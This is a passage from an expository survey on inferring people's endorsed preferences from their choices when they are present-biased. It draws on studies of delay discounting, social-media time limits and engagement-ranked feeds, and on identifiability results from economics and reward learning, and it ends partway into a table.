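Ahn and colleagues compared the adaptive method with a staircase method, which raises or lowers the immediate sum in shrinking steps depending on the last answer. People completed each method twice in a visit, except the online workers, who answered only adaptive questions. The table shows how well the two estimates of each person's discounting rate agreed, where 1 would mean that the two were identical for everyone.

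| Group | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, staircase | Adaptive questions needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 students, first visit | 0.961 | 0.903 | 7 |
| The same students, second visit | 0.982 | 0.946 | 6 |
| 35 patients with a substance use disorder | 0.973 | 0.892 | 11 |
| 808 online workers | 0.965 | – | 11 |

The staircase needed 27 questions to reach 0.9 with the patients, who were receiving in-patient treatment for addiction. The students' two visits were about a month apart, and adaptive estimates from the two visits agreed at about 0.8 after ten questions. These figures exclude people whose estimates were unusually uncertain, including 71 of the online workers. They are still good evidence that a few well-chosen questions can detect a lasting pattern in how someone chooses, including someone with an addiction.

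A repeatable estimate can still be wrong. Ahn and colleagues limited the learner to discounting rates (k) of at most 0.1 for the first 15 patients, and some patients' estimates ended up at that limit. A patient whose true rate was higher would get much the same wrong estimate in both sessions, which would count as excellent agreement. The researchers noticed the problem and raised the limit to 1 for the remaining patients. They also acknowledge that nobody knows a person's true discounting rate and that the method needs a model that fits people's choices well.

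Repeating the test cannot show whether a person endorses their impatience. Suppose a patient has resolved to wait for larger rewards but still takes $400 now over $800 in 150 days. If the resolution fails in the same way next month, the second estimate of their impatience will match the first. A patient who is content to take the money now would produce the same two estimates.

Every question in the task included an immediate payment, much as the scroller's assistant asked only about tonight. The fitted formula predicts different answers when both payments are in the future. With k at 0.01, $800 in 150 days is worth $320 today, so the person would rather have $400 now. If both payments are delayed by a year, the smaller one is worth $86 today and the larger one $130, so the person would rather wait for the larger one. The discounting rate describes both preferences equally well and does not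 show which one the person would stand by.

The estimate also depends on the person's condition at the time. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* describes a similar adaptive test that researchers gave to the same people with and without fasting. It had 35 questions each about money, food and music downloads. People discounted delayed rewards more steeply when hungry, and not only for food. An assistant that questioned someone before lunch to help plan their spending would get a precise estimate of their preferences when hungry.

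### How much phone use people would give up

A smartphone experiment comes closer to measuring the gap itself. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used an app to record the screen time of 1,933 American adults for about 15 weeks in 2020. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

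At the start, 42% said they used their phone the right amount and 0.5% said too little. The rest said too much, and on average wanted to cut their use by 34%. People can state such a wish in a survey without giving anything up, so the experiment also gave them a way to act on it.

Allcott and colleagues let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, although the surveys encouraged people to set them in line with their own ideal. About 89% set limits low enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. Access to the limits cut use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and still by 19 minutes a day in the final week. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

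The limits were much stricter than this reduction suggests, and would have cut total phone use by about 53 minutes a day if everyone had kept to them. Most people could postpone a limit when they reached it, in some cases after a wait of up to 20 minutes, and many did. Those who did had chosen one amount of screen time a day ahead and then used more. About half of the time participants saved on the six apps went to other apps, so they had not necessarily wanted less time on the phone overall.

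A second treatment tested whether using the apps was habit-forming. For three weeks, some participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three after that, because using the apps less had made it easier to keep doing so.

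Allcott and colleagues combined the two treatments in an economic model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they always followed the plans they made in advance. They attribute 48 of the 153 minutes, or 31%, to self-control problems. The limits directly reduced use by about 24 minutes in the first three weeks, and habit doubles this effect because each extra minute today also increases tomorrow's demand. People would choose 105 minutes in advance, so a learner that took the observed 153 minutes as the amount they want would overestimate it by almost half.

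The 31% estimate depends on the model, which predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as the old habit fades, but the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits remove all temptation. This assumption is cautious because people often postponed the limits, and most of the alternative assumptions give larger estimates. But the participants had agreed to install a tracking app at the start of the pandemic, and they were younger and more often female than American adults overall. The direct measurements of what people did with the limits are more reliable than the 31% estimate.

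The average also hides large differences between people. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A designer who corrected for the average gap would be wrong about both groups. An assistant that assumed everyone secretly wanted less screen time would also be wrong about many of the 42% who were content.

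### A feed that follows engagement

Social media companies already rank posts by predicted *engagement*, such as replying, sharing or lingering, and so treat behaviour as evidence of what people want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this approach with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

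People rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. The algorithm's selection was also 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 more hostile to political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking by engagement makes people spend more time on the site. So the ranking increased use while barely improving how people rated what they saw.

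These differences are small compared with the gap in the phone study, and they are averages over feeds. The audit did not record which tweets each person would have lingered on, so it cannot show that anyone clicked on what they had just rejected. It also covers only one moment for each participant, and the participants were on average younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. It does show that a system can follow engagement successfully and still move away from people's stated wishes, and that whether it moves toward or away from them can depend on the kind of content.

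Using people's stated wishes instead creates other problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's survey answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People may, on reflection, want a feed that flatters their side, or their survey answers may be biased, and the ratings are compatible with either explanation.

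### Two accounts of the same smoker

Smoking is the best-known case of two planners fitting the same behaviour. In 1988, the economists Becker and Murphy proposed a theory of rational addiction, in which smoking today increases the demand for cigarettes tomorrow and smokers take this into account. Gruber and Köszegi's 2001 version keeps the habit formation but adds present bias, so their smokers smoke more today than they would have chosen in advance.

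The two theories make very similar predictions about purchases. Under both, a temporary price rise weakens the habit and so reduces smoking for some time afterwards. Smokers under both theories also have a reason to cut down when they hear that the price will rise, because a weaker habit will then save them money. A present-biased smoker who understands the habit can respond early, just as a rational one can, so early reductions don't show which theory is right. Allcott and colleagues note that economists have sometimes taken them as support for the rational theory.

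The model in the phone study shows how complete the overlap can be. It represents self-control problems as a temptation, a fixed amount that the person adds to the value of consuming at the moment of choice. Allcott and colleagues explain that this gives predictions similar to Gruber and Köszegi's, and that removing the temptation while keeping full foresight gives Becker and Murphy's theory. In its simplest form, where people do not plan ahead, the model says that

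packs per week = taste + temptation + habit − price

if we measure everything on the right in dollars per pack and assume that a change of one dollar changes purchases by one pack. Suppose that two smokers both have a habit worth $2. The first has a taste for cigarettes worth $12 and no temptation. The second has a taste worth $9 and a temptation worth $3. At a price of $8, each buys six packs a week, and at $10, each buys four. Because they always buy the same amount, their habits also grow and fade together. A learner could choose any sequence of prices, watch for years, and never tell the two smokers apart. In the fuller model, where people do plan ahead, the formula for long-run use also treats temptation as an addition to a constant that includes taste.

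The theories nevertheless imply different taxes. If smokers are rational in Becker and Murphy's sense, the reason to tax cigarettes is the harm that smoking does to other people. Gruber and Köszegi's theory adds the harm that smokers do to themselves against their own plans. In the example, the additional tax for that harm is zero for the first smoker and $3 a pack for the second, who would have chosen in advance to buy three packs a week at the original price.

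A $3 tax cuts both smokers' purchases from six packs a week to three. This example assumes that the government returns the revenue to them and ignores later effects on their habits. The first smoker gives up three packs worth an average of $1.50 more than they cost, so the tax leaves this person $4.50 a week worse off. By the second smoker's own judgment beforehand, the same three packs were worth an average of $1.50 less than they cost, so this person is $4.50 a week better off. An adviser who picked the wrong theory would do as much harm as the right theory would do good, and could not detect the mistake from purchase records.

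Allcott and colleagues could estimate the temptation in social media because the time limits let them observe another kind of choice. Their payment of $2.50 an hour changed daily use by 56 minutes, so changing it by a full hour would take about $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced daily use by 24.3 minutes in the first three weeks, which is equivalent to 2.68 × 24.3/60, or $1.09 an hour. According to their model, a tax of that size would bring people's use down to what they would choose in advance. With no temptation, the tax would be zero. This calculation assumes that the advance choice is the one that matters, and whether a wish to bind oneself justifies that assumption is a separate question.

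They also tested how far ahead people look. Participants learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began, and correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. Someone who acted fully on that knowledge would have cut down by about 16 minutes a day in advance. In the second half of those three weeks, participants cut down by about 2 minutes a day. This is evidence against Becker and Murphy's far-sighted consumer, at least for phones. However, it concerns whether people take their habits into account, and someone could fail to do that without being tempted to break a plan.

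### Long sessions with opposite meanings

A platform designed only to make its users happy would face the same problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope that someone will take the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as the user's real ones, a normative assumption they state openly.

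Four numbers describe a session. Each item is worth v to system 2 while system 2 is interested, and after each item system 2 remains interested with probability q. Staying for another item means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user goes straight to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*.

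The session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested, and the user gains v − W per item for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W and brings no benefit. Adding the phases together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

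expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user doesn't visit at all.

Take W = 1 and v = 4, and compare a feed of long articles that hold the user's interest with a feed of short clips that are hard to stop watching:

| Feed | q | p | Items while interested | Items after that | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
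| Articles | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Clips | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Users stay for six items on average in both feeds, but the articles are worth seven times as much. The feeds differ only in having q and p swapped, which leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. In both feeds, for example, exactly 10% of sessions end after one item. A platform that sees only how long people stay therefore cannot tell the feeds apart, however many sessions it records.

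Suppose the platform experiments with its content and finds a change that lengthens the average session from six items to eight. With the articles, the change might hold system 2's interest for seven items instead of five, which raises the net benefit from 14 to 20. With the clips, it might raise p to 0.857. The user then watches six unwanted items instead of four, and the net benefit falls from 2 to zero. If the platform makes the clips any harder to stop watching, the user stops visiting, and engagement drops from eight items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly delete their accounts.

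Moreish content can be good for the user, because what appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2. Suppose a feed starts with q = 0.5, p = 0 and v = 4, and every increase in p raises v by twice as much. At first, the average session is two items long and the net benefit is 6. Raising p to 0.5 lengthens the session to three items and increases the benefit to 7, its maximum. If the platform keeps raising p until engagement peaks, the session lasts 11.6 items and the benefit is zero. Longer sessions therefore indicate a greater benefit until p reaches 0.5, and a smaller one after that.

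The platform needs some evidence besides session length. Kleinberg and colleagues propose combining behavioural data with small amounts of other data and interpreting the result with a model of the user's internal conflict. The decision to visit also provides some evidence, because system 2 makes it. But in the table's example, both feeds attract visits, which shows only that each is better for the user than staying away.

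### What it costs to steer the system

Users who know that an algorithm learns from their behaviour can try to teach it what they want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, builds on the two-system model to ask when this is worthwhile. In this version, system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm tries to maximise total engagement and infers the user's type from each acceptance or refusal.

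One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the singer's songs keep this person listening for 20 minutes on average, and calm music for 5. If they accept both whenever the service offers them, the service gets more listening time by playing the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, they have to accept the singer less than a quarter of the time, because a quarter of 20 minutes is 5. They like the songs, so each refusal means giving up some enjoyment.

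The strategy means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead. In a simplified example, suppose a song by the singer is worth 1 to this person, calm music is worth 3, and the service changes its recommendations after ten refusals in a row. The person gives up 1 on each of the first ten recommendations and then gains an extra 2 on every later one. If they give each recommendation 90% as much weight as the one before it, steering is just worthwhile. At 85%, they do better by accepting the singer from the start.

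Shirali calls the necessary foresight the "burden of alignment" and proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who plan beyond it can steer the algorithm toward their interests, while those who plan less far ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective. The horizon can be long, and it depends partly on other users, because those who really do prefer the tempting content make it harder for the rest to distinguish themselves.

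A small design change can reduce the burden considerably. The design can let users take an observable action that brings them no direct benefit, such as an extra click on a button. Because the action takes effort, they can use it to signal that they don't want something without having to refuse it.

This remedy works only if system 2 controls the decision to engage or click. It would suit the listener, who makes that decision calmly at the start of the working day. The scroller would have to refuse the videos at eleven at night, a decision they already get wrong most nights.

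## Proofs of recovery: assumptions about how the person plans

A learner can recover the endorsed reward from answers alone only if its designers first rule out enough planners. They choose a family of planner-reward pairs that they consider possible, and a list of queries that the learner may ask. The reward is identifiable if no two pairs in the family with different rewards predict the same answers to every query. In symbols, for any two pairs (p₁, R₁) and (p₂, R₂) in the family:

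if P(a | Q, p₁, R₁) = P(a | Q, p₂, R₂) for every query Q and answer a, then R₁ and R₂ are the same up to harmless rescaling

Two pairs of planner and reward may make all the same predictions as long as they have the same reward, because it then doesn't matter which planner is real.

Suppose the family is finite, meets this condition and contains the true pair. Every pair with a wrong reward then mispredicts the answers to at least one query, and the odds against that pair grow without limit if the learner keeps asking that query. Answers to other queries cannot reverse this in the long run, because the true pair fits all of them exactly. As long as the learner keeps asking the queries that rule out each wrong reward, the mix of queries affects only how soon it finds the right one.

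Designers can meet the condition by shrinking the family or by adding queries. Each proof below shrinks the family by assuming something about how the person plans or learns. Designers cannot confirm from the answers that the smaller family still contains the true pair, so any of these assumptions can be false without any sign in the data.

### Present bias of a known form

Economists usually model present bias with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. A payoff that arrives now counts in full, and a payoff t days away is multiplied by b × δᵗ. Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and b, between 0 and 1, further reduces the value of every delayed payoff. A smaller b means a stronger bias. The scroller has b = 0.5 and δ = 1.

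The calculation is simplest in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of scrolling divided by the probability of sleeping. With β = 1, the log-odds equal the gap between the two options as the person sees them:

tonight: 3 − 4*bw*

next week: *b*(3 − 4*w*)

Tonight's log-odds depend on *b* and *w* only through their product, *bw*. A person with *w* = 0.5 and no bias (*b* = 1) has log-odds of 1, and so does a person with *w* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. Both scroll on 73% of nights. Changing the stakes does not distinguish them, because every question about tonight compares some pleasure with *bw* times some benefit.

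A question about next week multiplies the pleasure by *b* as well, so the biased and unbiased person no longer have the same log-odds. The unbiased person's are still 1 (73% scrolling), while the biased person's are −0.5 (38%), which gives the 0.27 nats per answer found earlier. The learner can also solve for *b* and *w* without limiting itself to two hypotheses. Tonight's and next week's log-odds differ by 3(1 − *b*), so a difference of 1.5 means that *b* = 0.5, and tonight's log-odds then give *w* = 1.

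Adaptive selection helps here. When the two hypotheses are equally likely, the expected information gain is zero for a question about tonight and 0.065 nats for the question about next week. If nine of the ten questions on a menu concern tonight, a learner that picks at random wastes nine questions in ten.

The learner can do better still by choosing the stakes. For choices about next week, the two hypotheses' predicted log-odds differ by half the pleasure at stake, whatever the benefit. The best questions therefore pair a large pleasure with a benefit large enough that the hypotheses predict different likely choices. Suppose the choice is between a whole weekend of television (pleasure 6) and a weekend of good sleep (benefit 9). The unbiased person picks television 82% of the time and the biased person 18% of the time. The expected gain is 0.22 nats, and about five answers give odds of 100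 to 1, compared with 17 for the original question.

If the learner does not know β, which sets how noisy the person's choices are, it needs to ask another kind of question. The log-odds are β(1 − *bw*) for the low-stakes question about tonight, with one unit on each side, and β(3 − 4*bw*) for the high-stakes question. Four times the first minus the second equals β, so the learner can calculate β by adding the low-stakes question, which was nearly useless when β was already known.

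Even an identifiable reward can take many answers to estimate. With β known, 100 answers about tonight and 100 about next week would give an estimate of *w* with a standard error of about 0.14. A 95% interval around the true value would run from about 0.72 to 1.28, and scrolling scores higher for any *w* below 0.75.

The proof also relies heavily on what people say about next week. Because *b* is positive, *b*(3 − 4*w*) has the same sign as 3 − 4*w*, so the learner ranks sleep first exactly when the person usually picks sleep a week ahead. Assuming this form of present bias therefore lets the week-ahead answers decide the ranking, and whether they should decide it requires a separate argument.

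Those answers may also be unreliable. Suppose a person has no present bias and endorses *w* = 0.5, but likes to sound sensible, which adds 1.5 units to sleep when they are asked about next week. They pick scrolling 73% of the time for tonight and 38% of the time for next week, so the learner converges on the false conclusion that they want to sleep. The same habit can exaggerate a true finding. If the original scroller adds one unit to sleep to sound sensible, they pick scrolling for next week only 18% of the time. The learner then infers that b is about 0.17 and *w* is 3, and an assistant acting on that reward would give up nearly three units of the person's pleasure for one unit of benefit.

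### Whether people expect to give in

When a choice plays out over several days, what someone does depends on both how strongly they favour the present and how they expect to behave later. A *naive* planner favours the present but believes they won't do so again, so they expect to carry out their plans. A *sophisticated* planner has the same bias but knows it will return.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) adapts an example from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin that shows how much the assumption about how a person plans matters. Suppose someone must write a report, which takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday (numbers chosen to fit the paper's conditions). Effort feels twice as great to them when they have to make it immediately.

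On Thursday, writing the report now feels like 2 and writing it on Friday looks like 1.5. The naive planner expects to write it on Friday, so they wait. On Friday, writing it now feels like 3 and Saturday looks like 2.25, so they wait again and finish on Saturday, the worst of the three days. The sophisticated planner foresees Friday's delay, so on Thursday they compare 2 now with 2.25 on Saturday and write the report at once, just as a person with no bias would.

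A learner that assumes the wrong kind of planner gets the bias wrong. Both people weigh immediate effort 2 times as heavily as later effort. If the learner assumes the sophisticated person is naive, it infers from the early finish that this multiple is below 1.5. If it assumes the naive person is sophisticated, it infers from the late finish that the multiple is above 2.25. If Saturday were removed, both people would wait until Friday, so the example could not distinguish them.

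The same mistake can also distort the inferred reward. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan prove that a sophisticated planner who counts immediate costs double never incurs more than twice the lowest possible cost of a task, whereas a naive planner's cost can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If someone's delays raise their cost to five times the minimum, a learner that assumes sophistication and a multiple of 2 cannot attribute this to bias and may have to infer that the person likes working late.

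Offers of commitment can help separate the two planners. At six in the evening, an assistant could ask what the scroller would give up to have the phone lock itself at eleven. At six, the scroller sees a night of scrolling as a loss of half a unit. A sophisticated scroller expects to scroll on 73% of nights, so the lock is worth about 0.37 units. A naive one expects to scroll on only 27% of nights, through the random errors an unbiased person would make, and would give up about 0.13. The people in the phone experiment who gave up money to keep their time limits were presumably at least partly sophisticated.

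Often the learner has only a record of what the person did, which leaves out any plan they abandoned. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, work out what can be tested with such records. In their basic model, a person makes an early choice and then a later one, possibly with different preferences each time. The observer sees both choices on several occasions, with different options available.

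The following story has the same structure as two of their examples. Each evening, Alice either stays at home or goes to a friend's house, and late at night she sleeps, reads or watches a film. On Monday there is no film at the friend's house, and on Tuesday there is none at home.

Suppose Alice goes to the friend's house on Monday, stays at home on Tuesday, and sleeps both times. A naive planner would not do this. If Alice were naive, her plan on Monday must have been to sleep or read at the friend's house, and she must have preferred it to everything she could do at home. On Tuesday, she must have preferred some plan to sleep or read at home to everything she could do at the friend's house. These preferences contradict each other. A sophisticated planner could make these choices, because she knows that she will stay up if there is a film, so she avoids it.

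Now suppose Alice stays at home on Monday and sleeps, then goes to the friend's house on Tuesday and reads. On both nights she went where the film was but did not watch it. A naive planner might do this because she expects to watch the film and later changes her mind. A sophisticated planner would have foreseen that she would sleep at home and read at her friend's, whether or not there was a film. Her choice on Monday would then mean that she prefers sleeping at home to reading at her friend's, and her choice on Tuesday would mean the opposite.

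Echenique and Tserenjigmid turn these arguments into general conditions. If the early choice differs on every occasion, a record is consistent with naive planning exactly when it meets one condition, and with sophisticated planning exactly when it meets another. They exclude explanations in which the person is indifferent between the options, since indifference could explain any record.

These tests require observing the same person several times with different options, so an assistant that can arrange the options has an advantage over one that only watches. The results are still far from identifying the endorsed reward. They allow the early and late preferences to be almost anything, so they give no value for *w*, and they do not establish which set of preferences Alice endorses.

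Stronger assumptions yield values for the discount factors, but the usual shortcut for finding them can mislead. This shortcut, an earlier method by Blow, Browning and Crawford, checks whether a consumer could gain by moving a little spending from one period to another. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that some records pass this check although no sophisticated consumer with quasi-hyperbolic discounting would produce them. For other records, the full model determines both discount factors, with δ below 1, while the shortcut also accepts δ = 1. A designer using the shortcut could therefore mistake a person's ordinary impatience for something else.

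### Variables that change only the future

Economists have tried to infer people's patience from records of job changes, purchases and medical visits, without asking them directly about future trade-offs. They use *dynamic discrete choice models*, in which a person repeatedly picks one of a few actions, and each action affects both the immediate reward and the person's later situation. Rawat and Rust explain in their August 2026 review that these models, like most inverse reinforcement learning, assume the person maximises expected reward given their beliefs. In these models, choices look random because the person knows things the observer does not.

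Machine-learning researchers often assume instead that the person values some randomness for its own sake. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under standard settings, the two assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities. An observer therefore cannot tell from the record of choices whether an unusual choice had a hidden reason, which matters when an assistant is deciding whether to override it.

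The weight on the future is harder to recover. In 1994, Rust showed that choices in these models do not generally reveal the discount factor, and Magnac and Thesmar extended the result in 2002. A simplified version shows why. Let L(x) be the log-odds of scrolling in situation x, u(x) the immediate advantage of scrolling, F(x) its effect on the future, and d the weight on the future:

L(x) = u(x) + d × F(x)

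For any value of d, the learner can set u(x) = L(x) − d × F(x) and fit the record perfectly. For example, someone who rarely exercises may care little about the future or may find exercise very unpleasant. Magnac and Thesmar's work implies that, without further restrictions, no data on choices could prove such a model wrong, as *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) notes.

The reward is ambiguous even when the discount factor is known. Kang proves this by adding an arbitrary amount to the reward of every action in a situation and subtracting the discounted value of the amount expected to be added in the next situation. This doesn't change behaviour, just as the paired payment and charge for entering and leaving a room didn't. Magnac and Thesmar's remedy is to fix the reward of one action, the *anchor*, in every situation. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement,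 whose cost comes from outside the choice data.

The learner can then use the anchor to work out everything else. The ratio of two choice probabilities shows how much more the person values one action than another, including the effects on the future. Because the anchor's immediate reward is known, the learner can solve for the total value of each situation. Subtracting the discounted future value from an action's total value leaves its immediate reward. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict the person's preferences, which is fair if the aim is to predict behaviour in the same setting. But an assistant intends to change the setting, and two rewards that lead to the same behaviour before the change can imply different best actions afterwards. If the anchor's true reward varies with the situation, setting it to zero everywhere could do harm.

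To find the discount factor, economists look for an *exclusion restriction*, a variable that changes the future consequences of a choice but leaves its immediate reward alone. If situations x and y differ only in this way, u cancels:

L(x) − L(y) = d × [F(x) − F(y)]

Suppose the scroller's employer sometimes pays a bonus the next day for arriving rested, and the learner knows the bonus is worth 2 units. On bonus nights, the probability of scrolling falls from 73% to 50%, so the log-odds fall from 1 to 0. A future payoff of 2 lowered the log-odds by 1, so *d* must be 0.5. On ordinary nights, 3 − 0.5 × 4*w* = 1, which gives *w* = 1. The learner has recovered the endorsed weight without asking about next week, provided it may treat all of the person's discounting of tomorrow as bias.

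A second bonus, paid two days later instead of one, would test that last assumption. If the person has present bias and no ordinary discounting, the extra day makes no difference and they still scroll 50% of the time. If they have ordinary discounting at 0.5 a day and no present bias, the bonus is worth only a quarter as much to them as an immediate one, and they scroll 62% of the time. If the person does have present bias, about 150 nights with the later bonus would typically give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of present bias. Questions about next week at the original stakes would also take about 150 answers. Ordinary discounting at 0.5 a day shrinks next week's payoffs to almost nothing, so it predicts that the person picks scrolling about 50% of the time, against 38% with present bias. If the choice were between a weekend of television and a weekend of good sleep, the learner would need about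 21 answers.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that each restriction of this kind produces an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation has finitely many solutions but may have more than one. For example, suppose choosing sleep also brings a treat worth 1 unit tomorrow and an equal loss the day after. With ordinary discounting, their combined effect on the choice is d − d², where d is the discount factor. If the learner observes an effect of 0.21, d could be 0.3 or 0.7.

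If the person is present-biased, the learner has to find two discount factors. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025, text dated 2020) reduce this problem, for sophisticated planners, to a system of polynomial equations whose coefficients come from the data. They use the system to limit the number of possible solutions, and conclude that the data usually identify the discount factors but that precise estimates are hard to get. In a 2019 draft, Abbring and colleagues explain that the difficulty is in estimating each factor separately.

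The bonus example shows how large this difficulty can be. Suppose two days of delay reduce a payoff to 0.45 instead of 0.5, because the person has some ordinary impatience as well as present bias. With the later bonus, they would scroll on 52.5% of nights instead of 50%. The learner would need about 3,200 nights with each bonus to detect that difference at two standard errors.

Another proof, in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021), uses variation over time. It assumes that the person is sophisticated and has a fixed end date, and it recovers both discount factors and the rewards from how the person's choices change as that date approaches. The future changes over this period even if the immediate rewards stay the same.

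*Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* gives conditions under which choices exactly determine the preferences of time-consistent and sophisticated people, but only narrow those of naive and partly sophisticated people to a range. In data from a programme that provided insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Orissa, India, the paper's model classified just over two-thirds of the sample as time-inconsistent. The estimated present bias was considerable in both the naive and the sophisticated groups.

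In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang study women's decisions about mammograms, allowing for naivety, and report evidence of both present bias and naivety. Such estimates matter for policy because they suggest that some women who skip a mammogram would have wanted, in advance, to have one. However, an estimation program can return a number for present bias even when the data do not identify it, so the estimate needs a separate proof of identification.

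All of these results assume that the excluded variable has no effect on the immediate reward, an assumption that cannot be verified from the choices. Suppose thinking about tomorrow's bonus also makes scrolling half a unit less enjoyable tonight. The log-odds now fall by 1.5, and a learner that attributes the whole change to the future estimates d = 0.75. It then infers that *w* is about 0.67 and ranks scrolling above sleep, although the person's endorsed weight is still 1.

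### A bias that responds to failure

The scroller knows that late nights make them tired, but other people persist with a bad option because they misjudge how it turns out. Biechy and colleagues study whether an observer can detect such misjudgments. Their simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with its own unknown chance of success. The user learns by *Thompson sampling*, drawing a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picking the option with the highest draw. A biased user misperceives some outcomes but updates correctly on what they perceived. The observer sees the user's choices but not the outcomes.

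Suppose first that the bias is static, meaning the user misreads outcomes at a fixed rate regardless of what they believe. If they mistake half of all failures for successes, an option that succeeds 80% of the time seems to succeed 90% of the time, and one that succeeds 30% of the time seems to succeed 65% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really had success rates of 90% and 65% would see the same pattern of results. If the two users start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell them apart, however long the observer watches. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, standard classification methods were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. An observer who could also see the real outcomes would eventually tell the users apart.

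Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The more confident they are that an option is good, the more likely they are to see a failure as a success. In the simulations, such a user could get stuck on a poor option, and after 1,000 rounds had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one. This persistence also lets the observer detect the bias, by forcing one option to fail many times in a row and watching whether the user still chooses it.

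Suppose the user's initial beliefs about the option are equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, an estimated success rate of 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate falls to 5/22, or 23%. A user who perceived every failure as a success would raise their estimate to 21/22, or 95%. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is confident enough at the start, then for any required reliability, a finite number of failures is enough for the next choice to reveal the bias. Their formula guarantees that 260 failures are enough in the simulated case, but 16 were enough when they ran the simulation. A gentler version, which lets the user choose freely and interferes only when they pick the option being tested, took 27 rounds and imposed 40% fewer failures on unbiased users.

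The simulated bias in this test was extreme. With the settings used, a user with those starting beliefs would recognise fewer than one in 3,000 of the tested option's failures. The test also worked for weaker biases, but the two kinds of user became harder to separate, and for some settings 600 rounds were not enough. Nobody has yet tried the method on people.

It can also miss a static bias completely. Suppose a user overlooks half of all successes but always notices failures. An option that succeeds 80% of the time then seems to succeed 40% of the time. When the observer forces a failure, this user sees a failure, and so does an unbiased user whose option succeeds 40% of the time, so the observer still can't tell them apart. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would expose a static bias that turns some failures into successes, and whether watching alone could reveal confirmation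 bias.

The observer in this model already knows that the user wants their choices to succeed. The test detects a faulty perception and does not recover an unknown reward. Suppose the assistant tried the test on the scroller by showing only dull videos at night. Once the scroller expected no pleasure from them, they would scroll on about 12% of nights. They would look unbiased by the test's standards, but they would return to scrolling when the good videos came back.

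The test also burdens the person. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in a real service and that finding a bias does not make anyone better off. They argue for a strict ban on fabricated outcomes and would limit such tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented. A question about next week is much less disruptive, but it addresses a different bias.

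### What a stricter assumption costs

A designer who is not sure enough of any single planner to rely on one of these proofs can instead keep several possibilities and act cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit the data and the assumptions the *feasible set*. They find each action's largest loss under any reward in the set, then choose the action for which this loss is smallest. The chosen action's largest loss measures how far the data fall short of what the task requires.

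We can work this out for the scroller if the assistant has only the answers about tonight, which show that *bw* = 0.5. The loss is the average reward per night that the person gives up by taking the assistant's choice instead of the better option.

| Assumption about b | Values of *w* that fit | Best compromise | Calculated worst-case loss | Actual loss if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
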